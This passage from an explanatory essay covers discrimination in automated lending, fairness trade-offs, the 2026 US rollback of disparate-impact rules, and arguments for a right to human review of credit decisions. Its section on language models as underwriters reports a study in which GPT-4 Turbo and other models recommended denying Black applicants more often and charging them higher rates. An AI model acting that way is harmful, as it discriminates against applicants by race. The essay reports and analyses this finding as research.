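If most of those 430 people belonged to one racial group, the lender would have become more accurate and, by one reasonable standard, less fair. American lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of race, sex or another protected trait, as when an officer asks only Black applicants for extra paperwork. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A bank's $300,000 minimum for mortgages might have a disparate impact if it excluded far more Black than white buyers and the bank had no good business reason for it.

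The case for delegation rests mostly on disparate treatment. An officer who meets an applicant notices skin colour, accent and age within seconds and may act on them without realising it. A scoring model has no such information unless someone supplies it. An auditor can also run one application through the software twice, changing a single fact, and compare the results. This test works less well on an officer, who would probably remember the file.

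One argument against automated lending is that models can learn from records shaped by past discrimination. If officers once charged Black borrowers higher rates, the larger payments pushed some of them into default, and the records now make the whole group look riskier than it would have been on equal terms. Deleting race from the data doesn't solve this, because other facts can stand in for it. In 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with Earnest, a student lender, over AI models that "could lead to disparate harm" to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, according to the announcement quoted in Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college. A graduate with a spotless record could therefore be penalized for former classmates' defaults, and Black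 and Hispanic students more often attend colleges where that rate is high.

Software also repeats its errors. A prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants he or she handles, and they can try another bank. A flaw in Fannie Mae's software affects applicants at most of the lenders they might try next. But Fannie Mae can correct the flaw everywhere with one update, while no bank can change its staff's habits that way.

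### Prices and paperwork

Researchers who compare what Black and white borrowers pay usually face the objection that the lender knew something about their risk that the data omit. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) avoids this objection by studying American mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies guarantee the loans they buy, and they set their fee for this from a grid based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Lenders pay the same fee to cover default risk for any two borrowers in the same cell of the grid, so that risk can't explain why one is charged a higher interest rate.

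In a 2019 draft, Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home, and 0.036 points more on refinancing. On a $250,000 loan, the first gap comes to about $200 a year. The gap was about 40 per cent smaller among lenders that took applications online and priced loans by algorithm than among face-to-face lenders. The draft also found no discrimination in approvals among the online lenders.

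The published version is less favourable to software. It puts the total cost to minority borrowers at more than $450 million a year and finds that online lenders' gaps were similar to other lenders' on loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The online lenders did better only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency. The gaps could arise without prejudice if lenders charge more where competition is weak or where borrowers are unlikely to compare offers. An algorithm that sets prices to maximise profit can learn to do this as well as a salesperson, and perhaps better.

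Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied loans for which credit risk hardly mattered to anyone's decision. During the pandemic, the US government's Paycheck Protection Program guaranteed about $800 billion in loans to small businesses, while private lenders chose which businesses to serve. Highly automated online lenders made about 17 per cent of the loans in the study's data but more than half of those to Black-owned businesses. In an earlier draft, the researchers compared businesses in the same industry and area with loans of similar size, and found that Black-owned ones were still 12.1 percentage points more likely than others to have borrowed from an automated lender rather than a conventional one.

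Howell and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap, including a preference among Black owners for applying online, existing ties to a bank, and differences in fraud. None accounted for the whole gap, which was larger in places with more racial animus. They also found that banks that automated their processing partway through the programme then lent more to Black-owned businesses. This is stronger evidence because it compares the same banks before and after automation. Some of the increase came from automation making very small loans worth processing, rather than from a reduction in prejudice.

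The result supports automating the paperwork more strongly than it supports letting a model judge creditworthiness, because nobody in this programme had to predict default.

### Who gains from a better prediction

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, asked what happens when lenders replace an older statistical model with machine learning. They used both kinds of model to predict default on nearly 10 million American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. Machine learning was more accurate overall, but it was less likely to lower the estimated risk of Black and Hispanic borrowers than that of white and Asian borrowers.

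There are two possible causes. A flexible model might work out an applicant's race from other data, which the researchers call triangulation. Or it might find finer patterns in the ordinary financial data that happen to count against people whose finances are already weaker. Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the effect to the second cause. They then simulated a market in which lenders set interest rates using each model. With machine learning, slightly more people got loans and the gap in approvals between groups narrowed slightly, but the gap in interest rates widened. A lender could therefore report truthfully that its new model approved more minority applicants, even though the gap between their interest rates and those of other borrowers had grown.

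*How Costly Is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) identifies a problem in the data rather than the model. People with thin credit files (few past loans or cards on record) receive less reliable scores. One missed phone bill, for example, can affect a short record much more than a long one. In the credit records of about 50 million people, scores were about 5 per cent less accurate at predicting default for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10 per cent less accurate for the poorest fifth than for the richest.

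Building separate models for each group did little to narrow the difference, because the files held less information. A sound borrower with a thin file looks much like a risky one, and the lender refuses both. Blattner and Nelson estimated that if scores were equally precise for everyone, disparities in mortgage approval would shrink by about half. Human judgement helps here only if the reviewer has information the file lacks, such as the cash-flow data that helped young business owners.

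### Language models as underwriters

For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022, created 6,000 versions that varied the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Their main model, GPT-4 Turbo, recommended denying Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates than otherwise identical white applicants. To get the same approval rate as white applicants, Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher, on a scale from 300 to 850. The gap was widest among applicants with low scores. Models from three developers showed similar disparities.

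Adding an instruction to make unbiased decisions removed the difference in approvals and reduced the difference in rates. This is an early result about models that lenders would no longer choose, and the prompts stated the applicant's race, which a careful lender would leave out. Still, it shows that a language model can produce disparate treatment in the plainest sense, and that one sentence in a prompt may determine whether it does.

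Later work has moved from stated race to less obvious influences. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime et al., 2025) tested language models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. The format used to turn each table row into text affected both the models' accuracy and the disparities between groups, and some formats that improved accuracy made the disparities worse. Showing the models a few worked examples improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on fairness. *Biases in the Blind Spot* found effects of race and gender as well as the effects of wording and faulty English described earlier. Fluent English is partly a proxy for national origin, so telling a model to ignore race might not remove the effect of faulty English.

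A lender cannot assume that a loan officer will correct a biased recommendation. In an experiment by European Commission researchers, people were about as likely to follow biased recommendations as fair ones.

### Two fair measures that conflict

A model can produce unequal results even if it uses no protected trait and predicts equally well for everyone. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply to a lender that scores each applicant as low or high risk. In both groups, 5 per cent of low-risk applicants and 25 per cent of high-risk applicants would default. The lender refuses everyone scored as high risk. Group A has 200 such people and group B has 500, perhaps because members of B have lower savings.

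| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, approved | 800 | 500 |
| High score, refused | 200 | 500 |
| Would repay | 910 | 850 |
| Would repay but refused | 150 | 375 |
| Wrong refusals as a share of those who would repay | 16% | 44% |

The lender can truthfully say that its score means the same thing for every applicant, and a creditworthy member of B can reply, also truthfully, that they were nearly three times as likely to be turned away as a creditworthy member of A.

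The arithmetic leaves little room to satisfy both. At a 25 per cent risk, the lender refuses three people who would have repaid for every one who would have defaulted. It keeps out 50 defaulters in A and therefore 150 sound borrowers, and 125 defaulters in B and therefore 375 sound borrowers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, derived the general relation while studying predictions of reoffending. Let *r* be the share of a group that would default, *d* the share of refused applicants who would default, and *c* the share of defaulters the lender refuses. Then the share of sound applicants it refuses is

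*r*/(1 − *r*) × (1 − *d*)/*d* × *c*

Here *d* is 25 per cent for both groups, but *r* is 9 per cent in A and 15 per cent in B. As long as *r* differs, the lender can equalise wrong refusals only by changing *c* or *d* for one of the groups.

The lender could approve 313 of the 500 high-scoring members of B, which would bring B's rate of wrong refusals down to A's. With the earlier figures of €800 earned on a repaid loan and €5,000 lost on a default, those loans would cost the lender about €203,000. It would also refuse members of A with the same score as members of B it accepted, which is disparate treatment. Alternatively, it could equalise the rates by refusing about 265 low-risk members of A, which would help nobody.

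More information is a better remedy. Suppose bank-account data split the high scorers in each group into two equal halves, with risks of 10 and 40 per cent. The lender's break-even risk is 13.8 per cent, so it would accept the lower-risk half. The share of sound applicants it refused would fall from 16 to 7 per cent in A and from 44 to 18 per cent in B. The gap would shrink from 28 points to 11, both groups would gain, and the lender would earn more.

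Replacing the model with loan officers would not avoid the conflict, because officers who judged everyone's risk correctly and used the same cut-off would produce the same table.

### What US law now forbids

Two federal statutes cover discrimination in American lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 applies to housing, including mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 applies to credit of every kind. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, had included an "effects test" since 1977. Under this test, a practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means.

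The two-group example shows how the test worked. The lender's refusal rates of 20 and 50 per cent would be the evidence of unequal effect. The lender would answer that it had a legitimate need to avoid lending at a 25 per cent risk, which loses money. The dispute would then be about whether it could have met that need with fewer refusals in group B by buying the bank-account data.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, abolished the effects test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. As a result, an unintended disparity no longer breaches the regulation, however large it is. ECOA still forbids disparate treatment. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), it also forbids neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected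 trait.

The Bureau's main reason is the wording of ECOA, which makes it unlawful to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under other laws largely because those laws contain phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act. ECOA has no such phrase. The Federal Reserve relied only on congressional committee reports when it wrote the effects test, and the Bureau considers these reports too weak to outweigh the text.

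Critics read "on the basis of" differently. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report named that case as a guide for applying ECOA. Opponents also told the Bureau that a court setting punitive damages under ECOA must consider how far the violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are not. The Bureau replied that this requirement might only distinguish degrees of intent, such as recklessness and deliberate purpose.

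The Fair Housing Act is a harder case for the Bureau's textual argument. Its section on mortgage lending also has no language about consequences, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the section covers disparate impact. The Bureau answers that nearby provisions of that Act, including an exemption for property appraisers, make sense only if Congress had disparate impact in mind, and that ECOA has nothing comparable. That difference is real, but it makes the case for the rule depend more on fine points of drafting than the Bureau's phrase "plainly stated prohibition" suggests. Lower courts have not settled whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have assumed that it does and two have found that it does, with little analysis.

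The Bureau's other reasons concern policy and the Constitution. It fears that lenders who must avoid unequal results will start to consider race, which the constitutional guarantee of equal protection may forbid, and that they will hold back from new methods, including AI models that could extend credit to more people. Opponents answered that the Bureau had given no example of lenders considering race for this reason. The two-group example partly supports each side. Approving 313 high-scoring members of B to even out the rates would mean deciding by group, as the Bureau fears. But lenders could buy better data without deciding by group, and the old test called for alternatives of that kind.

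The change matters more in automated lending, because a model can use a stand-in for race that nobody meant it to find. Opponents argued that such cases would be very hard to bring without the effects test. The Bureau replied that neutral criteria could still be unlawful if they were proxies or pretexts for discrimination, and that any remaining gap was Congress's choice. A plaintiff must now show that someone intended the result, which is difficult when an algorithm selected the variable. The law is less clear when a lender's own tests reveal the effect and the lender keeps the variable. Industry groups asked the Bureau to confirm that statistical imbalances alone do not prove disparate treatment, but the Bureau declined and left the question to the courts.

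The Bureau does not know how many applicants the rule will affect. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, GAO, notes that the Bureau lacked the data to quantify lenders' savings and acknowledged that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit.

### The lawsuits and what remains

On 27 May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued the Bureau in the federal court in Washington. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test for bias, so they have a commercial stake in the case. The plaintiffs contend that the rule contradicts ECOA and that the Bureau skipped required steps in making it. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary* (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. The court has given both sides until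 12 January 2027 to file their arguments, and lenders must follow the rule unless a judge sets it aside.

A second suit followed on 29 October in Massachusetts. According to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), the plaintiffs are the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community developers. The National Consumer Law Center is among their lawyers.

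Someone can bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA even if both cases fail. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) advises lenders that private plaintiffs can still try. Plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that the Bureau is wrong, and they can expect little federal help. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces ECOA, announced on 7 August that it too would stop pursuing disparate impact.

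Mortgage applicants are better protected because the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on the Fair Housing Act still stands. It covers home-purchase, home-equity and home-improvement loans. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing its own disparate impact regulations and leaving interpretation to the courts, but it cannot overrule the Supreme Court. The loss therefore mainly affects people seeking other kinds of credit. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists credit cards, personal loans and car loans among the areas most affected. All refused applicants keep their right under Regulation B to a notice of the refusal.

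Some states fill part of the gap. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that bars lending criteria with a discriminatory effect unless they serve a substantial, legitimate interest that a less discriminatory practice could not serve. Mondaq's *FTC v. Illinois* (2026) notes that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers companies that offer credit cards. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that New Jersey has also adopted disparate impact rules, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has challenged in court. In September the attorneys general of 14 states, including California and New York, said they would keep enforcing disparate impact law, including in lending.

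A member of group B who was refused a mortgage could therefore challenge the lender's cut-off under federal law anywhere in the country. For a car loan, the outcome might depend on the state. From January, an applicant in Illinois could argue that the lender should have used the bank-account data. Where state law requires proof of intent, the applicant would have to rely on ECOA and hope the court rejected the Bureau's reading.

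## Whether applicants have a right to a human decision

An applicant who was refused a loan might object that no person had looked at the application, even if the lender had bought the bank-account data, passed every test for discrimination and predicted default better than any loan officer could. *The right to human decision* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that China, the European Union, the United States and the African Union, among others, have endorsed a right to have a person review important decisions made by AI. One of the paper's examples is a decision on who qualifies for a housing loan.

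### Three versions of the right

The ICML paper separates three proposals that go by the same name. Under a right to review, an applicant refused by software can ask a person to reconsider the case. Under a right to opt out, the applicant can ask in advance for a person to decide instead. Under a ban, no lender may leave a certain kind of decision to software, whatever the applicant prefers.

With a right to review, the man with the severance pay would apply, get a red light and then show someone his severance agreement and the date his pension starts. With a right to opt out, he would have to know before applying that his case was unusual, and he might wait weeks for an answer. With a ban, a person would examine his file without his asking, but also the file of every salaried applicant who wanted an answer in two minutes. Because a ban takes the option of an automated decision away from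 everyone, it needs the strongest justification.

Legislators have switched between banning solely automated decisions and letting people opt out of them. Shany (2023), in *From digital rights to international human rights*, traces the right to a 1978 French law that banned decisions about human conduct based solely on automated profiling. A 1995 EU directive instead gave people a right to opt out. Article 22 of the GDPR kept much of the directive's wording, but the CJEU has since interpreted it as a prohibition. The Council of Europe's revised data protection convention is milder and restricts significant automated decisions only when nobody has considered the person's views.

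A right to a human decision must also specify when a person must be involved. People have a part in every automated refusal, because they choose the model's data, goal and cut-off. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), concludes that the right is meaningful only if a person exercises judgement after the software has classified the individual. On this view, a bank could not satisfy the right by pointing to the managers who wrote an income rule.

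### Judging each case on its own facts

One argument for the right appeals to individual justice, the idea that each person deserves a judgement on their own circumstances:

1. A lender should judge each applicant on the facts of that applicant's case.
2. A model judges applicants by how earlier borrowers with the same recorded features behaved.
3. A person can consider facts and reasons that the model leaves out.
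4. A person should therefore decide each case, or at least be able to reconsider it.

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, connects the idea of justice in the particular case, which German lawyers call *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, to Aristotle's remark that general rules cannot settle everything about human behaviour. A more detailed model does not provide this kind of justice, because it still gives the same result to any two people with the same inputs. Binns suggests that a person who can look at further information and mitigating circumstances may be able to provide it.

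The argument works well for the man with the severance pay, whom the bank's rules treated as having no income. The bank could add a field for severance pay, which would help the next early retiree but not the next applicant whose circumstances nobody had foreseen. In *Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making*, Noto La Diega (2018) makes the related argument about judges that nobody can tell in advance which cases are easy. The severance case is an example, since the German system classed it as an easy refusal.

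Suppose an applicant missed four payments on her car loan last year because she overspent. The model estimates her risk of default at 25 per cent, and the lender refuses her. She might protest that she would repay, and she could well be right, since three in four people with her record would. But an officer reading the same file could not tell whether she would, and would also have to rely on experience with similar borrowers. Binns notes that individual justice, taken strictly, means disregarding what earlier cases have taught. A lender that did so could hardly predict repayment at all. Her case for a human decision would be stronger if she had missed the payments while in hospital, because a person could then learn something that her record did not show.

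Loan officers generalise too. Staff at a German bank turned down a customer because someone in the same line of business had once defaulted. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple decision trees using only a few facts could accurately reproduce judges' bail decisions. Bail decisions differ from credit decisions, and a judge who usually relies on a few facts may still respond to an unusual one. The paper gives unusual facts and errors in the data as reasons to let a person override a rule. Premise 3 is therefore true of people at their best, when there is more to find out. This supports a right to review for applicants who have new facts to offer, but not a ban on automated decisions.

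### Someone to bear the weight

A better form or a better model might satisfy individual justice. The argument from dignity is different because it would apply even if the software were always right. Its main recent defender is the philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever decides something that shapes another person's life owes that person recognition respect.
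2. Showing this respect requires someone who understands what the decision means for the person, endorses it and takes responsibility for it.
3. Software cannot do this, even when it reaches the same result as an expert.
4. A person should therefore make such decisions.

Recognition respect, a term Susienka takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, is the respect people are entitled to simply because they are moral agents. Susienka argues that people who hand over hard decisions also harm themselves, because they lose the habit of taking responsibility for one another.

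The woman with the missed payments has a stronger claim here than under individual justice. Even if the refusal is correct, someone should have considered what losing the loan would mean for her. But an officer who must follow the red light can only pass on the result, and Susienka holds that reporting an AI system's output is not enough. The officer would need the authority to approve her, and would then sometimes approve people who default.

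The argument also has an odd consequence for approvals. Suppose the bank's form had included a field for severance pay, and the software had approved the man in two minutes. Premise 2 implies that the bank would still have failed to respect him, but it is hard to say what he would have missed. Susienka accepts that some people may prefer a machine, for instance after repeated biased treatment. It seems more plausible that a lender owes a person's attention only to applicants it is about to reject.

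Whether lending belongs among these decisions is uncertain. Susienka's examples are judges, doctors and citizens, whose roles already give them duties towards particular people. A bank adviser who has known a family for twenty years may have a similar duty, but an online lender that has never dealt with the applicant before probably does not. Susienka expects the decisions most in need of protection to concern liberty, health and relationships, and leaves the boundary to public debate. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) draws the boundary more widely, placing credit approval beside healthcare and criminal justice as areas where humans should keep the final say or a power of review.

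*A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, offers another version of the argument. Deciding someone's fate implies power over them, so automated decisions may suggest to some people that machines rank above human beings. In a bank, however, the managers who chose the approval cut-off hold the power. A refusal expresses their authority over the applicant whether it comes from software or a clerk.

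A human decision does not guarantee dignity either. Huq points out that a person who goes before a human decision maker may have to hear a powerful stranger discuss their failings, and the stranger may simply dislike them. The woman who overspent would have to explain herself at a branch, perhaps to someone she knows, and she might well prefer to be turned down by a website. A ban on automated decisions would take away that option, while a right to opt out of automation or ask for review would let her choose.

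### The chance to be heard

The argument from participation is that people should have a say in important decisions about them, which requires a listener who can understand what they say and act on it. A form with fixed fields cannot do that, so applicants need a person. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who reads the GDPR as creating "a right to an opportunity to be heard".

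Being heard can matter because it changes the result. Only the man with the severance pay knew how much he had received and when his pension would start. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) argues that people need more than an explanation to contest a decision. They also need to see the data the system used about them, learn whether equally good models would have disagreed, try a few alternative inputs, and supply additional information. With these tools, the man could have seen that the bank had recorded no income and added his severance payment. Most of this can be done without an employee, but an employee has to judge how much a fact matters when the system has no field for it.

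Being heard may also matter for its own sake. The woman with the missed payments may want to tell her side even though it would not change the forecast. Huq cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others linking a chance to be heard with greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, though other researchers have challenged the evidence.

It is hard to measure how much people miss the chance to express their views when software decides. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns and other researchers adapted standard questions about fair treatment to decisions by algorithms. They dropped questions such as whether people had been able to express their views and feelings, because test participants found them hard to interpret when the scenarios were hypothetical and a computer made the decision. The study therefore measured whether people found automated decisions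 understandable, fair and deserved, but not whether they felt heard.

A hearing that cannot change the result has limited value. If the cut-off settles the woman's case, an officer who invites her to explain is either offering sympathy or pretending that the decision is still open. She may welcome sympathy, but a bank can offer it without changing who decides. The participation argument, like the argument from individual justice, is therefore strongest for applicants with relevant facts, and it supports giving them a way to submit those facts before the refusal becomes final.

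### Huq's four grounds

Huq examines the case for the right more systematically, considering four possible grounds and finding that none supports a general right. The article concerns decisions by the state, mainly in welfare and criminal justice. Private lenders usually owe applicants less than a government owes its citizens, so Huq's objections should be at least as strong in lending, except where they depend on public law.

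Huq first considers whether accuracy could justify a right to a human decision. American courts understand the right to an accurate decision as a right to a process with an acceptable error rate, not to a correct result in every case. Software often makes fewer errors than people in predictive tasks, so this ground tends to favour automated decisions. Errors may still fall more heavily on one group, but Huq treats that as a problem of equality, which a return to human decisions would not solve.

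The next ground is the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error emerged only because one person looked into it. Huq replies that reviewers will correct some mistakes like this one but will also reverse some correct refusals. Wealthier and better-informed people are more likely to appeal, so review may mostly help those who need it least. Huq cites American sentencing as a warning. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom in 2005 to depart from fixed guidelines, differences between judges grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

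Huq also argues that new facts are often irrelevant. If a law makes a benefit depend on a closed list of facts, an applicant gains nothing by telling an official about others. This argument is weaker in lending. A legislature that writes a closed list has decided what should count, but a bank uses a rule about salaries only to estimate whether the applicant can repay, so the severance pay is relevant by the bank's own standard.

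Where the data or inputs are poor, Huq would correct the system, since a successful appeal may help only one person and delay a solution for everyone. On this view, an error does not wrong the applicant unless the system was flawed. The German bank's system was flawed, but adding a field to it next year would not get the man with the severance pay a loan this year. The bank might also never have learned that it needed the field if an adviser had not handled his case. Huq allows that individual reviews may help diagnose wider faults, which is a better argument for them than Huq's conclusion suggests.

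Huq's third ground is the character of the decision itself, which critics say lacks reasons and treats people as members of a group. Huq answers that designers put reasons into a system when they choose its goals and data. On the complaint about group treatment, Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. If the screen turns out not to be blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight, because her belief depended on this particular screen.

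Huq thinks the difference matters when an authority blames someone for a past act, because a penalty deters people only if it depends on what they did. It matters less for predictions. A lender may therefore estimate the woman's risk from the records of similar borrowers. Its case would be much weaker if it accused her of lying about her income because many applicants from her district had lied. That accusation requires evidence about her, which a person or a program could check.

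The fourth ground is automation's effect on society. Automation makes power easier to exercise and gives an advantage to organisations with a lot of data. Huq takes these concerns seriously but doubts that individuals filing separate appeals can correct an imbalance of power. Lending gives some reason to agree, because an applicant who persuades one lender to reconsider does not affect the risk threshold that Fannie Mae applies to thousands of others.

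### Alternatives to a person for every case

Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system must not depend on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It must also satisfy due process, privacy and equality requirements, which Huq leaves for later work. Susienka cites Huq's article as support for a right to a human decision, although Huq argues for nearly the opposite. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) more accurately describes the proposal as a demand for better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

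The proposal would help the man with the severance pay if he could show that the bank's data were inadequate. But an applicant can learn almost nothing about how well a system works from one refusal, so someone with access to many cases would have to enforce the right. Lenders also cannot fully test their systems' calibration on the people they refused. The industry's usual standards offer little protection against a fault that the whole industry shares. And a well-calibrated score did not prevent the unequal rates of wrong refusals in groups A and B.

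The legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), also rejects the existing right, concluding that Article 22 has failed in all its aims, from ensuring accurate decisions to protecting dignity. Adams-Prassl proposes giving people more control over automated decisions through human involvement "before, after, and above the loop", where the loop is the process that produces each decision. The usual demand is for a person inside the loop.

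In lending, debt counsellors could be involved before the loop, helping to design the form and commenting on the cut-off. A counsellor who had advised early retirees might have noticed the missing field. After the loop, the man could challenge his refusal. Above the loop, a supervisor could look for patterns across thousands of files, such as a run of refusals among people in their sixties with large savings. This combination would meet much of Huq's objection to relying on appeals, while giving the man a remedy for his own case. But a bank could choose the advisers and supervisors itself, and they might be reluctant to criticise the cut-off.

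### Which credit decisions are consequential

Most defenders of the right limit it to important decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR requires a legal or similarly significant effect on the person but sets no minimum loan amount. According to Huq, EU data protection authorities say the article usually doesn't cover targeted advertising, but may if the advertiser knows of a person's vulnerabilities. By that reasoning, whether a loan refusal is significant could depend on the applicant's circumstances.

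Mortgages are the clearest case in lending for a right to a human decision, because a refusal can determine where a family lives for years, and another lender may well use the same software. A store card usually matters much less, because a shopper who is refused one can pay another way or do without. The amount of money is a poor guide to how much a refusal matters. If a tenant's rent is due on Wednesday and her wages arrive on Friday, a €300 overdraft could save her from falling into arrears, while a refusal would do little harm to someone with savings. The tenant also needs an answer by Wednesday, so a right to have a person review the case within a month would be useless to her.

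If a phone company, a shop and a bank all rely on the same bureau score, their refusals can together shut a person out of ordinary credit, even if no single refusal is serious. The score then matters more than any one decision based on it, which is another reason to apply Article 22 to the credit bureau, as the CJEU did.

Human review adds a cost that matters most for small loans. Suppose it takes €30 of an employee's time to examine an application. For a loan that earns €600 if repaid and loses €6,000 otherwise, this would lower the break-even risk of default from 9.1 to 8.6 per cent. For a store card that earns €40 or loses €400, it would lower the break-even risk from 9.1 to 2.3 per cent, and the shop would refuse nearly everyone with a blemish on their credit record. If an employee examined only one store card application in ten, the average cost would be €3 and the break-even risk would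 be 8.4 per cent. A ban on automated decisions, though meant to protect applicants, would thus deprive many of them of small loans, whereas a right to review would cost much less.

Delay can do the same damage, because a human underwriter may take weeks over a mortgage and the seller may not wait. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most firmly on a human decision where the stakes are highest, despite strong evidence that automation works well in such fields. High stakes make accuracy more important, so they don't justify replacing a good model with a less accurate person. But they also make it more worthwhile to spend €30 checking a refusal, a small cost beside the lender's other mortgage expenses and the applicant's possible loss.

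The case for a human decision is therefore strongest when an applicant has new facts with which to dispute a mortgage refusal, and in that situation it supports human review before the refusal takes effect. For an overdraft, a quick way to correct or add information may serve the applicant better than an appointment. For a store card, it may be enough to test the system regularly and let people correct errors in their records. A ban on automated decisions does not seem justified for any of the three products.

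### What borrowers say they want

Surveys of borrowers mostly concern mortgages. The Ohio mortgage lender Lower commissioned the polling company Pollfish to survey 1,000 American consumers on 9 September 2026. *Nearly half of Americans comfortable with AI mortgage decisions* (Once, 2026) reports that 49.2 per cent were comfortable with AI approving or denying a mortgage application. With a sample of this size, the true figure could easily be three points higher or lower, so the survey does not show whether a majority of consumers were comfortable.

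The wording changed the answers by more than the margin of error. When the question was about AI "determining whether you qualify for a mortgage", 64.7 per cent were comfortable, although the question that used "denying" described nearly the same decision. Perhaps people imagined a preliminary estimate, or perhaps "denying" made them think of being refused.

Among people who had already used AI for a question about a mortgage or loan, 72.1 per cent were comfortable, compared with 41.1 per cent of the rest. Judging from these figures, about a quarter of the respondents had done so. A product executive at Lower concluded that people trust AI with more once it has saved them time. But people who already trusted AI may have been the first to use it, and Lower has a commercial interest in the executive's explanation.

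If an unexpected problem threatened to delay or prevent the closing of the purchase, 54.4 per cent of respondents would turn to a human loan officer, 28.4 per cent wanted a person and AI working together, and only 7 per cent chose an AI assistant alone. Many respondents must therefore have been comfortable with an automated approval or refusal but still have wanted human help with a problem. That view is closer to supporting a right to human review than a ban on automated decisions.

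In a 2026 survey by the financial services firm Cotality, 55 per cent of consumers preferred to work with a human when securing a mortgage, up from 46 per cent a year earlier. WTOP, which reported the result, gave no sample size. The question was about whom people want to deal with, and a borrower may want an adviser to explain the paperwork without minding that software assesses the risk. Still, the rise is some evidence against the view that people will stop wanting human decisions as they get used to machines. The Regulatory Review raises that possibility for government decisions, and Huq suggests that what seems dehumanising today may seem ordinary to our children.

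Lenders can use such surveys to estimate how many applicants might use an opt-out and when they want help. The surveys can also provide evidence of harm if many people report feeling humiliated by automated refusals. But they cannot establish a right, because a right is meant to protect people even when most others would not miss it. If nine in ten borrowers were happy with software, the man with the severance pay would still have had nowhere to enter the relevant facts. Neither Once nor WTOP gives separate figures for people whom a lender had refused, and a right to review exists mainly for them.

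## What reasons a refused applicant is owed

A refused applicant can use a review well only if they know what to dispute. The bank could give several kinds of explanation, and some would have helped the man with the severance pay more than others.

### Four kinds of explanation

The bank could describe how its system works in general. It might write, "We compare each applicant's income, spending, account history and credit bureau score with fixed limits, and we refuse applicants who have no current income." The American scoring company FICO offers this kind of explanation. *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (Lui, Lamb and Durodola, 2025) reports that repayment history makes up 35 per cent of a FICO score, amounts owed 30 per cent, length of credit history 15 per cent, and new credit and credit mix 10 per cent each. These figures show what usually matters,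 but not why a particular person got a low score.

The bank could instead name the factors that counted in his case: "We refused your application because our records show no current income." Or it could give what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have altered the result: "We would have approved the loan if you had applied after your pension began." That would be true, but it would lead him to wait ten months for a loan he can already afford.

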